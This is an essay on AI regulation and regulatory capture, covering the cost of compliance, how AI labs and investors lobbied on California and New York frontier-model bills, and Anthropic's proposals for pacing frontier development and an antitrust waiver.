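AI could make compliance cheaper. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the think tank LawAI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including safety tests, incident monitoring and transparency reports. AI models can already draft much of the paperwork, so estimates from 2021 and 2023 probably overstate what paperwork costs now.

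They propose an "automatability trigger". A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once software could do most of the compliance work at a set price. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and either made an untrained person at least 50% more likely to be able to engineer a pathogen or halved the cost of doing so.

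Testing whether a model is dangerous now takes human experts, which a small developer may not be able to afford. Under the sample text, the law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every covered firm for at most $10,000 per model, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to produce a summary that people could check.

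This would limit the cost for every firm, whereas a revenue threshold only exempts the small ones. It would also give software companies a reason to build the test, because they would expect a market for it. But O'Keefe and Frazier admit that officials would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves, and that dangerous abilities might arrive before the tools to detect them, in which case the law would start too late. Some costs would also remain, because certain tests need people and software can't shorten a required six-month wait before releasing a model's weights.

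The 1% limit on missed models may be the hardest condition to meet. To be 95% sure that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models they already knew to be dangerous, without a single miss. Far fewer than 300 such models exist, so the law might never take effect, even if the test were excellent and cheap.

The trigger also does little for the largest developers, who can already afford a million-dollar evaluation. It makes more sense for companies that spend around $10 million on a model, or for the AI Act's high-risk rules, where compliance costs a ten-person firm about €200,000. Legislators who adopt the trigger could add a final date on which the duties start, regardless of what the tools can do by then.

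## What AI companies asked lawmakers for

Frontier laws cost the largest developers a very small share of their revenue. This is one reason critics are suspicious when those developers support the laws, since a company can easily welcome a rule that costs it 0.3% of revenue if the same rule would ruin a competitor.

If frontier labs were using regulation to keep rivals out, one would expect them to have supported costly duties, opposed exemptions for small firms and gained an advantage from the final texts. Stigler's theory also allows for another kind of capture, in which an industry gets a rule too weak to constrain it. In that case, one would expect the labs to have opposed the duties and accepted the exemptions.

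### What the labs wanted changed in SB 1047

Most large developers disliked California's SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) told Senator Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. It praised President Biden's executive order as part of its preferred federal approach, but President Trump revoked the order five months later. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns.

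Anthropic first opposed the bill, then came to mildly favour it. In July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support it without a long list of changes. It wanted legislators to drop the planned state agency for frontier models and the duty on cloud companies to check their customers, and to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports. Under its proposal, the state would mostly have punished companies for lying about their safety plans or after a catastrophe, without dictating what the plans contained. Legislators accepted many of the changes. On August 21, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still had doubts about the mandatory audits.

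A company trying to shut out smaller rivals probably would not have sent the July list. Anthropic asked for lighter duties on itself and for officials to be able to raise the threshold, which would have exempted more developers. It also proposed covering a company that modified someone else's model only if the company spent at least $10 million or a tenth of the model's original cost, whichever was greater.

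Anthropic, which sells AI models, asked lawmakers to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. The section was unrelated to catastrophic risk, as Anthropic said, but deleting it could have hurt small firms, which benefit most from uniform prices because they can't negotiate discounts.

### Investors and open-weight developers

Venture investors argued that SB 1047 would protect big companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, said that start-ups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers, while large software companies already had "armies of lawyers". It thought the bill's $100 million threshold gave start-ups little protection, because many had raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, so a start-up that raised $150 million and trained five models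 at $30 million each would have been exempt.

The firm argued more convincingly that the bill covered anyone who modified a covered model, however little they spent. Two weeks later, legislators fixed much of this problem by exempting modifications that cost less than $10 million, close to what Anthropic had suggested.

Andreessen Horowitz also told Wiener that nearly every major developer had concerns about the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's claim that the bill would benefit big tech. The big developers may have misjudged their own interests, but they had many lawyers to assess how the bill would affect them.

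Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would concentrate AI even more in a few large companies. In a joint letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) asked Wiener for changes to protect open-source developers. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that even exempt start-ups could lose out if the bill's liability rules discouraged Meta from publishing its models, because those that couldn't afford to train their own would lose access to free ones. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

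On this issue, one of the world's largest companies was on the same side as the start-ups. Developers of closed models had the opposite interest, because they would gain if fewer free models were available. A threshold that exempts small firms doesn't remove that motive. Anthropic develops closed models, and although its letters don't show that it acted on the motive, this accusation of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss than the one about legal fees.

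### The laws that passed

SB 53 resembled what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports. Legislators removed the bill's requirement for outside audits in September 2025, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Endorses California AI Safety Bill SB 53*. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8. Two technology trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, were still lobbying against it, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

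Industry pressure probably helped to remove the audits, although the dates don't show which companies' pressure mattered. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz had both criticised the audits in SB 1047. Large developers gained by escaping a duty, which fits the kind of regulatory capture in which companies get rules weakened. The change also saved would-be competitors the same expense.

OpenAI wanted to avoid duplicating compliance work. In an August letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed that the state treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with its own rules. That would have saved effort for any developer active in Europe, but a start-up selling only in the United States would have gained little.

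Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field", according to the California State Senate. This suggests a competitive benefit for Anthropic, which had the best record of keeping such commitments, so it had the least new work to do. The disadvantage fell on other large developers that had promised safety frameworks but done less to implement them.

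In New York, IBM and Meta opposed the RAISE Act because they thought small developers could not comply. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025). The bill therefore exempted the small firms that these two very large companies were defending. As Stigler noted, small firms attract political sympathy, and a large firm can use that sympathy to its own advantage.

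### Sacks, Amodei and the campaign money

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that start-ups were among its most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it.

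The point about customers is weak, because a company can value the start-ups that buy its models and still want to stop others from building competing ones. The exemption is better evidence, since it protects small firms whatever a company's motive for supporting it. Amodei had given KQED a more self-interested reason for liking SB 53's distinction between large and small companies: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

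Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence. OpenAI (2025) counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year, on subjects from hiring to deepfakes, and one company could not have prompted most of them.

Both sides have put money into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that prefers a single national policy to separate state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. At that point the opponents of state rules had about six times as much money, so if political spending determines regulation, they were in a stronger position than Anthropic to influence it.

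### Heavier duties for the same few companies

Anthropic has asked for much stricter rules since 2024, still aimed at the largest developers. The June 2026 row below is based on The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei asked for | Who would be covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published safety plans, with liability after a catastrophe | Developers of models costing over $100 million |
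| July 2025 | Published safety frameworks and test results | Developers with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| June 2026 | Outside testing, and government power to block a release | Developers using over 10^25 FLOP, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending |
| September 2026 | Slower development and evaluators inside each lab | All US frontier companies |
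| November 2026 | Risk assessment before training, and a limit on using new models to build their successors | Developers of new frontier models |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that he first preferred transparency because a detailed law might have missed the real dangers. He changed his mind when Claude Mythos Preview showed how well models could hack, and he now wants a system similar to the one for approving aircraft.

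OpenAI moved in the same direction. In July 2026, Lehane welcomed the California, New York and Illinois laws (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). In August, after hacking incidents involving its own models, the company asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September it endorsed four more bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for auditors, according to Nair of Forkast. So the first prediction of the capture theory, that large developers back costly duties, was wrong in 2024 but right by 2026.

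The second prediction is still wrong, because Anthropic's revenue threshold rose fivefold between its 2025 and 2026 proposals. But the $1 billion spending test would cover a newcomer with huge investments and no sales, a kind of company that California's law mostly exempts. Anthropic has good reason to fear such a competitor, and the public may too, because it could build an equally dangerous model.

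Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules for a few rich labs will let those labs write the rules and then shut everyone else out. A high threshold for coverage protects a company like his only as long as it stays high. Andreessen Horowitz similarly worried in 2024 that officials would have too much freedom to redefine which models SB 1047 covered. Legislators could address much of this concern by letting officials raise a threshold but not lower it, as Anthropic suggested at the time.

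### The request for an antitrust waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the speed of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

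Such an agreement could make the labs safer and also make them a lot of money. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and competitors make it obsolete in two months, it has to earn $500 million a month to pay for itself. If the labs all agree to launch half as often, $250 million a month is enough. Customers wait longer for better models, and the labs have less reason to cut prices.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, reacted within days. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). He was giving his own opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was warning about a future barrier, since a month earlier he had called competition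 between model developers "pretty ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)).

Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, and the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. A 2014 government statement already allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's Lehane said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to do so.

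The statement doesn't cover agreements about training or release dates, so a waiver would matter most for the conversations that most resemble cartel behavior. Amodei described his request as a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

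A slowdown by the leaders alone would help their competitors. The best open-weight models were about four months behind in 2026, so a three-month pause could remove most of the lead. Ferguson's moat would appear only if a law also held back the followers. Amodei does want regulation for every American frontier company, because a voluntary pact would not bind those that refuse to join. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accepts that he may mean well but argues that the result would be a cartel benefiting Anthropic, with rules that only rich, established companies could easily meet. That would depend on whether the rules covered small developers, and Anthropic's June proposal did not cover them. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected more convincingly that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules among themselves.

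The proposal in Amodei's November 30 essay relies less on agreement between companies. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help develop its successor, which a qualified agency could extend if it thought this necessary. If a lab launched a model every two months, each model would have little or no time to work on the next. The wait would slow the most automated labs, including Anthropic, more than followers whose staff still do most of the research.

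### What would reveal a motive

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion explains its politics. Anthropic has an interest in how AI is regulated, but so do Andreessen Horowitz and Meta. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more when the shops were closed. Support for a ban therefore didn't show which motive a person had. A lab's executives may have both kinds of motive, sincerely fearing AI and welcoming rules that benefit them.

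Better evidence comes from choices where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and bars new frontier models from capabilities research for 14 days. No law required either. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before it announced the delay, and it can use idle training chips to serve customers. The evidence would be stronger if Google had overtaken Anthropic by January and the company still extended the delay.

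A company's record over time may also help in judging its motives. Amodei called for regulation before the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic had little market share to protect, which counts against the idea that he invented the danger to defend a lead. But Anthropic wanted light duties when it was smaller and began asking for binding ones around the time it took the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Both self-interest and Amodei's own explanation fit this timing, since the models also became more dangerous over the same years.

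A lab that mainly wanted honest testing should be content to let officials choose evaluators with no funding or family ties to it. The American Conservative describes such ties between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face hack. Amodei's June proposal would allow testing by a government agency, but also by private organisations that the government authorises.

Private documents would be the most useful evidence, especially drafts of amendments that companies sent to legislators and internal forecasts of how a rule would affect competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony. The investigation concerns deceptive practices and risks to consumers, so investigators may never ask about lobbying.
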